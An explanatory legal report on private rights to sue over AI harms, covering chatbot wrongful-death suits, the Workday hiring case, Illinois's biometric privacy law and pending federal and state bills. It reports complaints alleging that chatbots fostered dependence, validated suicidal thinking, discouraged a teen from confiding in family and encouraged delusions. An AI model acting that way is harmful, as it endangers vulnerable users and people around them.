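# Should People Harmed by AI Have a Private Right to Sue Developers and Deployers?

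## What a private right of action is, and what people harmed by AI can already sue for

A private right of action, whether written into a statute or implied by it, lets a private person sue over a violation. Without one, only a public body, usually an agency or a state's attorney general, can enforce the statute, and an injured person can do little more than complain to that body. Under the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, for example, someone who receives an illegal robocall can sue the caller for statutory damages, a fixed sum of $500 per call, without proving any financial loss. Courts can also find a private right in a statute that doesn't mention one, but since the Supreme Court's decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), federal judges do so only where they conclude that Congress intended it.

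Legislators in the United States disagree about whether new AI laws should include a private right of action. How much such a right would add depends on what people can already sue for, which is a fair amount. An injured person can bring claims for negligence and product liability under law that judges developed case by case, long before anyone drafted an AI bill. Older federal statutes against hiring discrimination also let a rejected applicant sue after filing a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

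The possible defendants are developers and deployers. A developer builds or substantially modifies an AI system. A deployer uses it, as an employer does when it screens job applicants with software it bought. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it builds the models behind ChatGPT and also runs the chatbot.

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm the law compensates. Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness, only that the defendant supplied a product with a defect that caused the injury. California, which has most of the chatbot suits, treats a design as defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design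 caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove the benefits, which helps a plaintiff who has never seen the company's engineering files. A missing warning can also be a defect, but fault still matters to some extent, because a company must warn only of risks that it knew of or could have known of.

### The chatbot deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with an invented character on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). She also kept Google and the founders as defendants.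 According to Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, the judge found enough in the complaint to suggest that Google had helped launch and sustain the app while knowing of its dangers, and that the founders' personal involvement gave the court jurisdiction over them.

At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. Garcia never had to prove hers, because she and several other families settled with Character Technologies and Google in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* points out that they settled before the court reached the merits. The decision that later plaintiffs rely on is therefore one trial judge's reading of one complaint, and it does not bind any other court.

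Adam Raine was 16 when he died on April 11, 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT as a study aid the previous September, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary of the complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), say GPT-4o cultivated Adam's psychological dependence, validated his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The complaint, as quoted in Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, alleges that when Adam worried his parents would blame themselves, the chatbot told him he did not owe them his survival. The Raines plead strict liability under the consumer-expectation test, as well as negligence and wrongful death. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing the death, blamed misuse of the product and said ChatGPT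 had directed Adam to seek help more than a hundred times.

More suits quickly followed. California allows similar cases from different counties to be coordinated before one judge, and in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy granted coordination for twelve of the suits, now titled the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines, the family that had sued first, opposed it. Murphy stayed every case until a coordination judge took over, which risked delaying the Raines' earlier suit.

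Five of the eight suits in the original motion concerned deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* lists the ages of the dead as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so most were adults, although most people know these as cases about teenagers. In four of the five, the families also claim negligence per se, a theory under which breaking a statute meant to protect people like the victim counts as a failure of care. The statute here is California's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The theory lets private plaintiffs use a law that only prosecutors can enforce directly, but they still have to prove causation and injury, which a private right of action with statutory damages can spare them.

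By late July 2026 there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). On December 1 there were 33 (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, from the local outlet Focal News, 2026). The alleged harms have also widened. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy filed a separate California suit alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

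Progress toward a verdict has been slower. Judge Ethan Schulman, who now runs the coordinated cases, approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Neither that approval nor Murphy's coordination order decides liability or sets a trial date, and Swift said the litigation could take years.

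### When the victim never used the chatbot

One of the twelve cases involves the killing of someone other than the chatbot's user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut after months of talking with ChatGPT. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. Fortune (2025) called it the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide and the first chatbot death case to name Microsoft. The estate is seeking damages and an order forcing OpenAI to install safeguards. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court.

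OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the Soelberg case because the state case covered the same issues. Seeborg refused in April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* sets out his reasons, which explain how a bystander's claim differs from a user's. Both estates plead the same causes of action, but a jury could find that the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused a suicide without finding that it caused a killing, or the reverse. The claims about warnings could also differ, because OpenAI may have known that a user could harm himself without knowing that he could harm someone else.

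The bystander's case is harder in one respect, because another person's crime comes between the chatbot and the injury, and defendants have long argued that a crime they could not foresee breaks the chain of causation. OpenAI made this argument about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, telling a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In other respects the bystander is better off. Adams, for example, did not accept any terms of use or misuse the product, and no warning on her son's screen would have reached her.

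Cases like this depend mostly on what the company knew. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed for a woman who says her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk her, opens with negligent entrustment, the old rule against giving something dangerous to a person you have reason to think will misuse it. OpenAI says it suspended the man's account as soon as it heard of the situation, while the woman's lawyer says the company had refused to act for months. If the lawyer is right, it should be much easier for her than for the Florida plaintiff to show that the harm was foreseeable.

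### Mobley v. Workday

Hiring software raises another difficulty, which is whom to sue. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screen applicants with software developed by Workday. None hired him. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, in federal court in California. That makes practical sense, since no employer had rejected him more than a few times and they all used Workday's software.

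The discrimination statutes bind employers, and Workday was not one of the companies that had refused to hire Mobley. He argued that the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. On this theory, if companies delegate the first round of screening to Workday, it does an employer's traditional work on their behalf and is liable as they would be. Judge Rita Lin accepted the theory in July 2024, at the pleading stage. She distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the claim of disparate impact, which requires a plaintiff to show that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, but not that anyone intended the harm.

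In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective action under the federal age discrimination law, open to applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's tools had screened out since September 2020. Unlike in a class action, people have to opt in, but the collective could still be very large, because Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period. Preliminary certification means only that the applicants are similar enough to proceed together for now, and Workday can ask the court to split them up after the exchange of evidence. The company denies that its tools discriminate, and Lin's 2024 and 2025 rulings do not decide whether they do.

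Mobley could bring this case without an AI statute because Congress wrote a private right of action into the age discrimination law decades ago. But he also needed a judge willing to interpret the word "agent" broadly.

### What stands in a plaintiff's way

Strict liability covers products, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. Ayanian writes that courts have typically treated software as a service. This is generally true, but the California decision Ayanian cites is a 1984 dispute about sales tax on punch cards. In *Garcia*, however, Conway ruled that words and ideas are not products but that a plaintiff can still challenge the design of the app that delivers them. Mondaq reads her ruling as leaving the product question open, and a federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would settle it by statute.

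Plaintiffs who can't sue under product liability can still reach a jury with a negligence claim, though they have to prove carelessness, which is more work. In California's coordinated litigation against social media companies, the judge dismissed the product liability claims in October 2023 but let the negligence claim proceed against all the defendants, as she recounts in a later decision, *Courts Ruling re Defendants Motion to Strike Third Party Misconduct* (2024). In March 2026, juries in California and New Mexico found social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

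Causation is probably the harder problem. California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and people who kill themselves have often been ill for a long time. Soelberg's estate itself describes a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe", which helps show that he was vulnerable but also helps OpenAI argue that he would have become dangerous anyway. The lawyers for Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, seem to have chosen their facts with this argument in mind. Tech Justice Law (2026) stresses that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

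Free speech is the broadest defense because it would defeat both negligence and strict liability claims. Character Technologies compared Garcia's suit to failed suits over songs, films and video games, in a passage reproduced in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Judge Conway replied that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Later defendants can still make the company's argument, and an appeals court may disagree with her.

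Many companies' terms of use also send disputes to private arbitration, where there is no jury and little publicity. These terms are more likely to bind adult users than bystanders, who have not agreed to them, or minors, who can usually void contracts they made. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users' claims into arbitration, but that case is about competition in cloud computing and is of little help in predicting how a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI would fare.

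Plaintiffs also have trouble getting evidence, most of which is on the defendant's servers. Adams's estate built its complaint on conversations that Soelberg had happened to post on social media. The woman in the stalking case needed a judge to order OpenAI to hand over her ex-boyfriend's chat logs. The judge did so within days of her filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A rejected job applicant may not even know that software made the decision. A lawsuit lets a plaintiff compel the release of documents, but the plaintiff has to know enough to file one first.

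### Section 230 and the autonomy defense

Section 230, a provision of a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post therefore sues the poster, not Facebook. Section 230 is a poor fit for a chatbot's answer because no other user wrote it. A company could argue that the model only recombines what other people wrote, in response to a user's prompt.

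The early cases did not settle whether Section 230 protects AI companies, because they were decided on other grounds. When the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia over a false statement that he had embezzled money, OpenAI argued that the recipient knew the statement was false and that its terms warned of errors (Ballard Spahr, 2024). It won in May 2025 without a ruling on Section 230. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies relied on free speech and product law. The best indication comes from the social media litigation, where a California judge again rejected the Section 230 defense in November 2025 and sent three cases toward trial, according to *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025). Those companies host other people's content, so if Section 230 doesn't block claims about the design of their platforms, it should be even less likely to block claims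 about a chatbot's own sentences, although appeals courts may disagree.

In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, tried to remove the doubt by introducing the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have withdrawn the immunity wherever the conduct behind a claim involves the use or provision of generative AI. The bill would have removed a defense without creating a new right to sue. It was rather broad, since "use" might cover a social network with one AI feature. That December Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz objected, and a single objection is enough to defeat such a request.

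Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability, or blame the plaintiff. The law changes little in the chatbot cases, because OpenAI's main arguments are about whether ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, whether it was misused, and what the company could have known. It may matter more once people start suing over AI agents that took actions nobody asked for.

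### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration's approach centers on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that liability under current law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland (2026), *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. The president has also said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

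The cases give this position some support. Plaintiffs have got into court with legal theories older than the internet, and the companies have changed their products. OpenAI announced parental controls within weeks of the Raine filing, and Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended chats in November 2025. It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed to these changes, because regulators and legislators were pressing both companies at the same time. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general have since sued OpenAI too.

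The legal experts Eastland consulted are doubtful. There are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent does damage or how careful a developer has to be, and responsibility is hard to divide when developer and user both shape what a model does. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, calls it "unsettled" whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. Two cases support these doubts. Garcia's took fifteen months to reach a private settlement, which gives other developers no guidance on what reasonable care requires. More than a year after the Raines sued, the parties in San Francisco are still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product. Liability can't work in place of rules unless companies have some idea of what they will be liable for, and so far they have had to guess.

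Negligence and product liability also have a limit that no precedent will remove. They compensate people for injuries, and lawyers bring such cases when the injury is serious enough to justify years of expense. A company therefore faces little risk of being sued under either if it skips a safety test but hurts nobody, or if it costs a million people a few dollars each in ways they cannot easily prove. A statute with a private right of action and damages fixed in advance could reach the second case.

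## Illinois's biometric privacy law and the fight over federal privacy bills

Illinois has had a statute of that kind since 2008. The Biometric Information Privacy Act, or BIPA, covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of hand or face geometry. It applies to a good deal of AI because face-recognition software turns photographs into face templates. Legislators passed it after the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint. Its customers had no say over who might buy their fingerprint data, and they could not change their fingerprints if the data was stolen.

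A company that wants this data must first tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It may not sell the data, and it must publish a schedule for destroying it. The text in Justia's *2022 Illinois Compiled Statutes* (2022) also requires the company to protect the data with the care that is reasonable in its industry. An employer with a fingerprint time clock can meet most of these duties with a one-page form and a short policy.

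The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20* gives "any person aggrieved" by a violation the right to sue. For each violation the plaintiff may recover $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, or the actual loss if that is larger. A winning plaintiff can also recover attorneys' fees and obtain an injunction. The legislature did not define "aggrieved" or explain what counts as one violation, and companies and plaintiffs litigated both questions for years.

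### Rosenbach, Cothron and the 2024 amendment

Hardly anyone used the act until 2015, when Illinois residents sued Facebook and other companies over software that recognized faces in photos. A later case against the amusement park Six Flags made it easier to sue under the act. Stacy Rosenbach's 14-year-old son gave the park his thumbprint in 2014 to collect a season pass, and she alleged that it had neither explained in writing what it would do with the print nor obtained a release. She did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused the print, and in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously held that she did not need to. The court reasoned that the act gives people control over their biometric data, and that a company takes away that control when it skips the consent procedure. It also reasoned that the act was meant to prevent harms such as identity theft,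 so making people wait for them before suing would defeat its purpose.

In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court decided *Cothron v. White Castle*, brought by a restaurant manager who had to scan her finger to see her pay stubs and use a work computer. By four votes to three, the justices held that the company violated the state's biometric privacy act with every scan, not just the first. Two weeks earlier the court had given plaintiffs five years to sue under the act.

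Together, those rulings expose employers to very large damages. A worker who scans in and out each day, 250 days a year for five years, makes 2 × 250 × 5 = 2,500 scans. At $1,000 per scan, the employer could owe that worker $2.5 million if it was negligent, or $12.5 million if it was reckless. A negligent employer with 40 such workers could owe $100 million. White Castle estimated its exposure at more than $17 billion. The majority replied that a trial judge can award less, because under the statute a plaintiff "may" recover damages. It also suggested that the legislature clarify the law. White Castle later settled for about $9.4 million, less than a thousandth of its estimate.

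The legislature responded with an amendment that took effect in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation. The worker in the example can recover $1,000 for all 2,500 scans, or $5,000 if the employer was reckless. Passing the data to someone else, such as a payroll vendor, is a separate violation with its own cap.

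Hundreds of millions of dollars then depended on whether the cap applied to pending suits. Three federal trial courts ruled that it did not. On April 1, 2026, the federal appeals court for Illinois reversed all three in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, as Maatman, Ryan and Zmick recount in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), the court reasoned that the amendment changes only the damages, not what companies must do, and that Illinois applies changes in remedies to pending cases.

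Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect settlements to shrink, though state courts are free to disagree with a federal court about Illinois law. Jackson Lewis' *BIPA Cases* raises the possibility that some cases will also have to leave federal court, because one person's state-law claim generally needs more than $75,000 at stake to be heard there, and a single violation is worth far less. Class actions are still worth bringing. In *State contractor exemption doesn't shield UP from truckers' IL fingerprint scan suit*, Bilyk (2026) reports that potentially thousands of truck drivers can proceed against Union Pacific over fingerprint scans. If there were 5,000 drivers, minimum damages would still be $5 million.

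### What the lawsuits have produced

According to Heller (2024), *Analyzing the Legal Landscape of BIPA Preemption*, people largely ignored the law at first, and then came a "near explosion" of litigation. Power 107's *SECURE Data Act offers 'clear, enforceable' privacy rules*, which is hostile to the suits, reports thousands of them over the past decade. New suits have followed the amendment, and some concern AI products directly. In June 2026 a federal judge let a class action over face scans in Apple's Photos app proceed (Bilyk (2026), *Apple can't shake huge class action over Photos face scans*). Another suit alleges that Walmart made voiceprints from customers' phone calls (Kimery (2026), *Walmart sued over alleged voiceprint collection from customer calls*). Another proposed class action alleges that the chatbot Grok stores the facial data of people who upload photos for editing (Law360,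 *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans*).

The largest payment came from Facebook, whose software suggested names for the faces in users' photos. The judge rejected a $550 million settlement as too small and approved one for $650 million in 2021. About 1.6 million of the nearly 7 million class members filed claims, and most received a little under $400. The lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15 percent. The individual payments were that large mainly because most class members didn't file claims; if everyone had filed, each would have received less than $100.

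Later in 2021 Facebook shut the system down and said it would delete more than a billion face templates. It had reasons besides the lawsuit, including a 2019 federal privacy order. The effect of a BIPA lawsuit is clearer in the case of Clearview AI, which copied billions of photos from the internet to build a face-search engine for police and others. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the company under BIPA in 2020. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States and to stop serving Illinois police for five years. The people whose faces it had copied got no damages.

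A separate class settlement with Clearview did offer compensation, but as a 23 percent stake in the company, which could not afford a large payment. The stake was worth about $52 million on paper when a judge approved the deal in March 2025, and the class's lawyers asked for roughly 39 percent of whatever it brings in. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia objected to the deal, partly because it did little to restrain Clearview and gave the company's victims an interest in its success.

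BIPA has also led companies to withhold some products and features from Illinois residents. Sony does not sell its robot dog Aibo there because the dog recognizes faces, and Google switched off face recognition on its home cameras in the state. In 2018 Google also withheld from both Illinois and Texas a feature that matched selfies to paintings, even though only the attorney general could have sued in Texas. So at least some companies are avoiding the consent rules themselves, not only class actions.

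### Texas, where only the attorney general can sue

Texas has had a similar law in its present form since 2009. Companies must inform people and get their consent before capturing a fingerprint or face scan for a commercial purpose. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, far more than in Illinois, but for over a decade no attorney general sued anyone under the law. The first suit, against Facebook's parent company Meta, came in February 2022. By then Illinois users had been in court for almost seven years, and Facebook had agreed to pay them and turned off its face recognition feature.

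Once Texas acted, Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay $1.4 billion, more than twice the Illinois settlement. In May 2025, Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion, though that deal also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing. The money went to the state, so Texans whose faces Facebook had scanned got nothing directly.

Supporters of attorney-general enforcement can fairly cite these sums, which no BIPA class action has matched. But the Meta case is poor evidence that an attorney general would have achieved this without private lawsuits, because private plaintiffs had already identified the violation and shown that it was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Texas also hired private law firms to help with the case, which suggests that even a large state lacked the staff for it.

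### The arguments for and against private suits

Advocates' main practical argument for a private right of action is that public enforcers have limited capacity. In *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that government enforcement usually addresses systemic problems. If a company ignores one person's request to delete their data, she argued, that person has no recourse without a private right of action. According to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero in *SECURE Data Act*, the House Republicans who drafted the bill answer that most states chose the same approach, since the "so-called consensus framework" in state privacy laws has no private right either. Fitzgerald replies that technology companies lobbied for that framework, so its popularity with legislatures is weak evidence of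 how well it protects people.

Civil-rights groups can draw on a longer history of private enforcement. In 1968, in a case about a barbecue chain that refused to serve Black customers, the Supreme Court observed that Congress had expected to rely partly on private suits to enforce the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Enforcement still relies partly on them. In fiscal 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission received about 88,500 charges of discrimination but filed 111 lawsuits. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wants a similar arrangement for algorithms. The bill it publishes, the *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), provides for enforcement by a federal commission, the states and private plaintiffs.

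Business groups reply that a person turned away by a restaurant has been injured, while someone whose employer forgot a consent form often has not. The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform has argued since 2019 that private privacy suits mostly enrich lawyers and leave class members with little. The ACLU of Illinois defends the private right in *Protect BIPA* (2024) as the feature that distinguishes the law from similar ones and makes it a model for other states. Federal appeals courts have also taken the injury more seriously than the Chamber does. In the Facebook case, one held in 2019 that making a face template without consent invades a concrete privacy interest, even if the company never misuses the template.

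The record on fees partly supports both sides. The lawyers' 15 percent share in the Facebook case was modest for a class action, and few people would hire a lawyer to recover $400. But the Clearview class may wait years to receive very little, while the ACLU's suit, which sought no damages, changed what the company could sell.

Industry's best argument has been that BIPA pressures companies to settle, because the possible damages are so large that they can't risk a trial even with a good defense. In the only BIPA class action known to have reached a jury by 2023, jurors found in 2022 that the railway BNSF had recklessly violated the act 45,600 times, once for each truck driver in the class. At $5,000 per violation, the judgment came to $228 million. After *Cothron*, the judge ordered a new trial on damages because the amount was discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million. The 2024 amendment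 would not have reduced the $228 million award, which counted each driver only once.

Small firms are even more exposed, since BIPA has no exemption based on size. Its defenders answer that a firm of any size can avoid liability by getting a signature. That argument is persuasive for an employer with a time clock, but weaker for a company such as Clearview, or an AI developer collecting photos from the web, which has no practical way to ask the people pictured for consent.

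### The federal bills of 2022 and 2024

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a 2022 bill, was an attempted compromise. It would have let people sue for actual damages and an injunction, but not for a fixed sum per violation. They would have had to wait until two years after the law took effect, then notify federal and state enforcers, who would have had 60 days to decide whether to take part. A company facing a demand for an injunction would have had 45 days to fix the problem. The bill exempted many small businesses from private suits. It would have displaced most state privacy laws but expressly preserved BIPA.

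A House committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2. The Chamber of Commerce still opposed the private right to sue, while Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the bill's enforcement was too weak, partly because of the delay. California's leaders objected to losing their state's stronger law, and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, did not bring the bill to a floor vote.

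Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican who chaired the House committee, tried again in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). It dropped the two-year wait and replaced the earlier procedure with a 30-day notice period for most suits, during which a company could avoid an injunction by fixing the violation. Plaintiffs alleging serious harm could seek damages without giving notice. The bill would have displaced Illinois's BIPA, as Quinlan (2026) notes in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, but would have let people suing over biometric violations in the state recover the damages BIPA had set.

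The Lawyers' Committee and other groups turned against APRA after a June 2024 draft removed its civil-rights protections. House Republican leaders disliked its private right of action, and the committee canceled its vote on the bill minutes before the meeting was due to start. EPIC had supported both bills despite disagreeing with their preemption of state law, because it thought their privacy rules were stronger than most states'. Advocates could accept the private right as a compromise, but business groups and Republican leaders could not, even without statutory damages for most claims.

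### The SECURE Data Act

The current House Republican proposal, the SECURE Data Act, introduced in April 2026, contains no private right to sue. People could ask companies to correct or delete their data and could opt out of its sale, but only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general could enforce those rights. Before suing, the agency and the attorneys general would have to notify the company and give it 45 days to fix the problem. Under the text published by GovInfo, a company that did so and promised not to repeat the problem would have committed no violation. Fitzgerald objects that this would protect even a company that had secretly sold people's locations, even though the damage was already done.

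The bill would also remove some existing rights to sue. It would repeal the Video Privacy Protection Act, a 1988 law that lets people recover statutory damages from companies that disclose what they watch. It would bar states from enforcing any law that "relates to" its provisions, and that ban could cover BIPA, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape*.

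In exchange, Illinois residents would get narrow protections. The bill's definition of biometric data excludes anything generated from a photograph, video or audio recording, and its definition of a consumer excludes people acting as employees. Facebook's face templates, Clearview's database and White Castle's finger scans would probably fall outside the biometric protections for consumers. Courts would have to decide whether BIPA still applies to data and people that the federal law does not cover, and companies would have good reason to argue that it does not.

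Republicans on the committee say businesses need one national standard in place of 22 state laws. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that Gus Bilirakis, who chairs the subcommittee, also argued that people in states without a privacy law have no protection now. This is a fair point, but a federal minimum that left stronger state laws alone would help those people too. Tech Policy Press' *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises* argues that dropping the earlier compromise is especially risky now that the FTC has become politicized. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of Congress passing a comprehensive privacy law in 2026 was "vanishingly small."

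### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill on training data

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had tried to withdraw Section 230 immunity from AI companies in 2023, took the opposite approach from the House Republicans. Their AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, introduced in July 2025, would let individuals sue anyone who uses their personal data or copyrighted work without express prior consent. Use would include training a commercial generative AI model and generating content that imitates a person's data or work. In the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025), Blumenthal said consumers needed legal tools of their own, "not relying on government enforcement alone."

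Consent would have to be a clear, informed act that covers the specific use. AGORA's full text of the bill, *S2367 AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act 2025* (2025), rules out consent that a company obtains by deception or by making people agree to more data use than its service reasonably needs. If other companies will receive the data, the company would have to name each of them in a notice separate from its terms of service, and a hyperlink would not be enough. In a lawsuit, the company would have to prove that consent existed.

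A successful plaintiff could recover the actual loss, three times the profit the defendant made from the data, or $1,000, whichever is largest. Punitive damages, an injunction and attorneys' fees would also be available. Companies could not use arbitration clauses or class-action waivers to keep these claims out of court, and stronger state laws, including BIPA, would remain in force.

The bill does not award $1,000 "for each violation," the wording that caused the trouble in *Cothron*. But a developer that trained a model on data about 10 million people without their consent would still owe at least $10 billion. Writers and artists would also gain a claim that copyright law does not give them, because they could sue without registering their work, and the bill contains no fair-use defense. That defense is important to developers. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's use of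 lawfully bought books to train its models was fair use.

The bill's breadth is also its main weakness. The duty to get consent applies to any person in commerce, not just AI companies, and "covered data" includes any information that relates to a specific individual. The bill has no exception for journalism or for information already public, so as written, a newspaper would need permission from the people it writes about. Courts would probably prevent that under the First Amendment, but Congress would do better to write the exception into the bill.

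The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. As of mid-2026, WTFVote's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) listed no later action. Both this bill and the SECURE Data Act will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

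## Colorado and California: attorney-general enforcement, private suits and safe harbors

While Congress was still debating, Colorado passed the first general law on AI decisions in May 2024. It covered software that plays a substantial part in deciding who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. The law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to test for bias and offer rejected people an explanation and an appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce these duties, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

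The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) omitted a private right of action and also barred use of the act as "the basis for" a private suit over violations of the act "or any other law." That wording would probably have ruled out negligence per se, the theory that lets families in the ChatGPT cases base negligence claims on a criminal statute. The act did not affect claims available under earlier law, and it gave companies a defense against the attorney general if they found and fixed their own violations while following a recognized risk-management standard.

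### Why Colorado chose the attorney general

The bill had no private right to sue when Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced it. That version let local district attorneys enforce the law alongside the attorney general, but legislators later removed that power. Leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone looks like a concession to business. Consumer Reports' *What You Need to Know About Colorado’s AI Law* (2025), which defends the act, lists exclusive enforcement among the features that keep burdens on companies low.

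Governor Jared Polis signed the bill "with reservations" and complained of a "complex compliance regime," according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). The attorney general's office, by contrast, had testified that the bill had too few guardrails. A month after the signing, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser set out their plans in a letter from the State of Colorado (2024). They wanted fewer disclosures in advance and more investigation by the attorney general after the fact. They also wanted to clarify that a consumer's "right of appeal" meant a complaint to the attorney general, who could decide whether to investigate.

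In a December 2024 letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024), 13 groups urged legislators to let consumers and district attorneys sue. Privacy Daily (2025) reported that several advocates repeated the request at a hearing that month. The request doesn't seem to have got far. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) gives seven examples of issues on which the two sides firmly disagreed, which include the duty of care and the cure period but not a private right. By mid-2025 Consumer Reports was asking for either a private right or more money for the attorney general.

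The dispute that summer was over who would pay damages. Rodriguez proposed joint and several liability, which lets a plaintiff collect the whole award from either the developer or the deployer. Simon (2025), in *Colorado's AI Act*, describes a six-day session that attracted about 150 lobbyists, where a tentative deal collapsed after Rodriguez removed the exceptions to that rule. Legislators settled for postponing the act from February to June 30, 2026.

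### The xAI lawsuit and SB 26-189

The act never took effect. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court, arguing that the act violated the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. Weiser agreed to hold off on enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes the resulting court order, which bars him from opening an investigation until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order also covers any law that replaced the act in the same legislative session.

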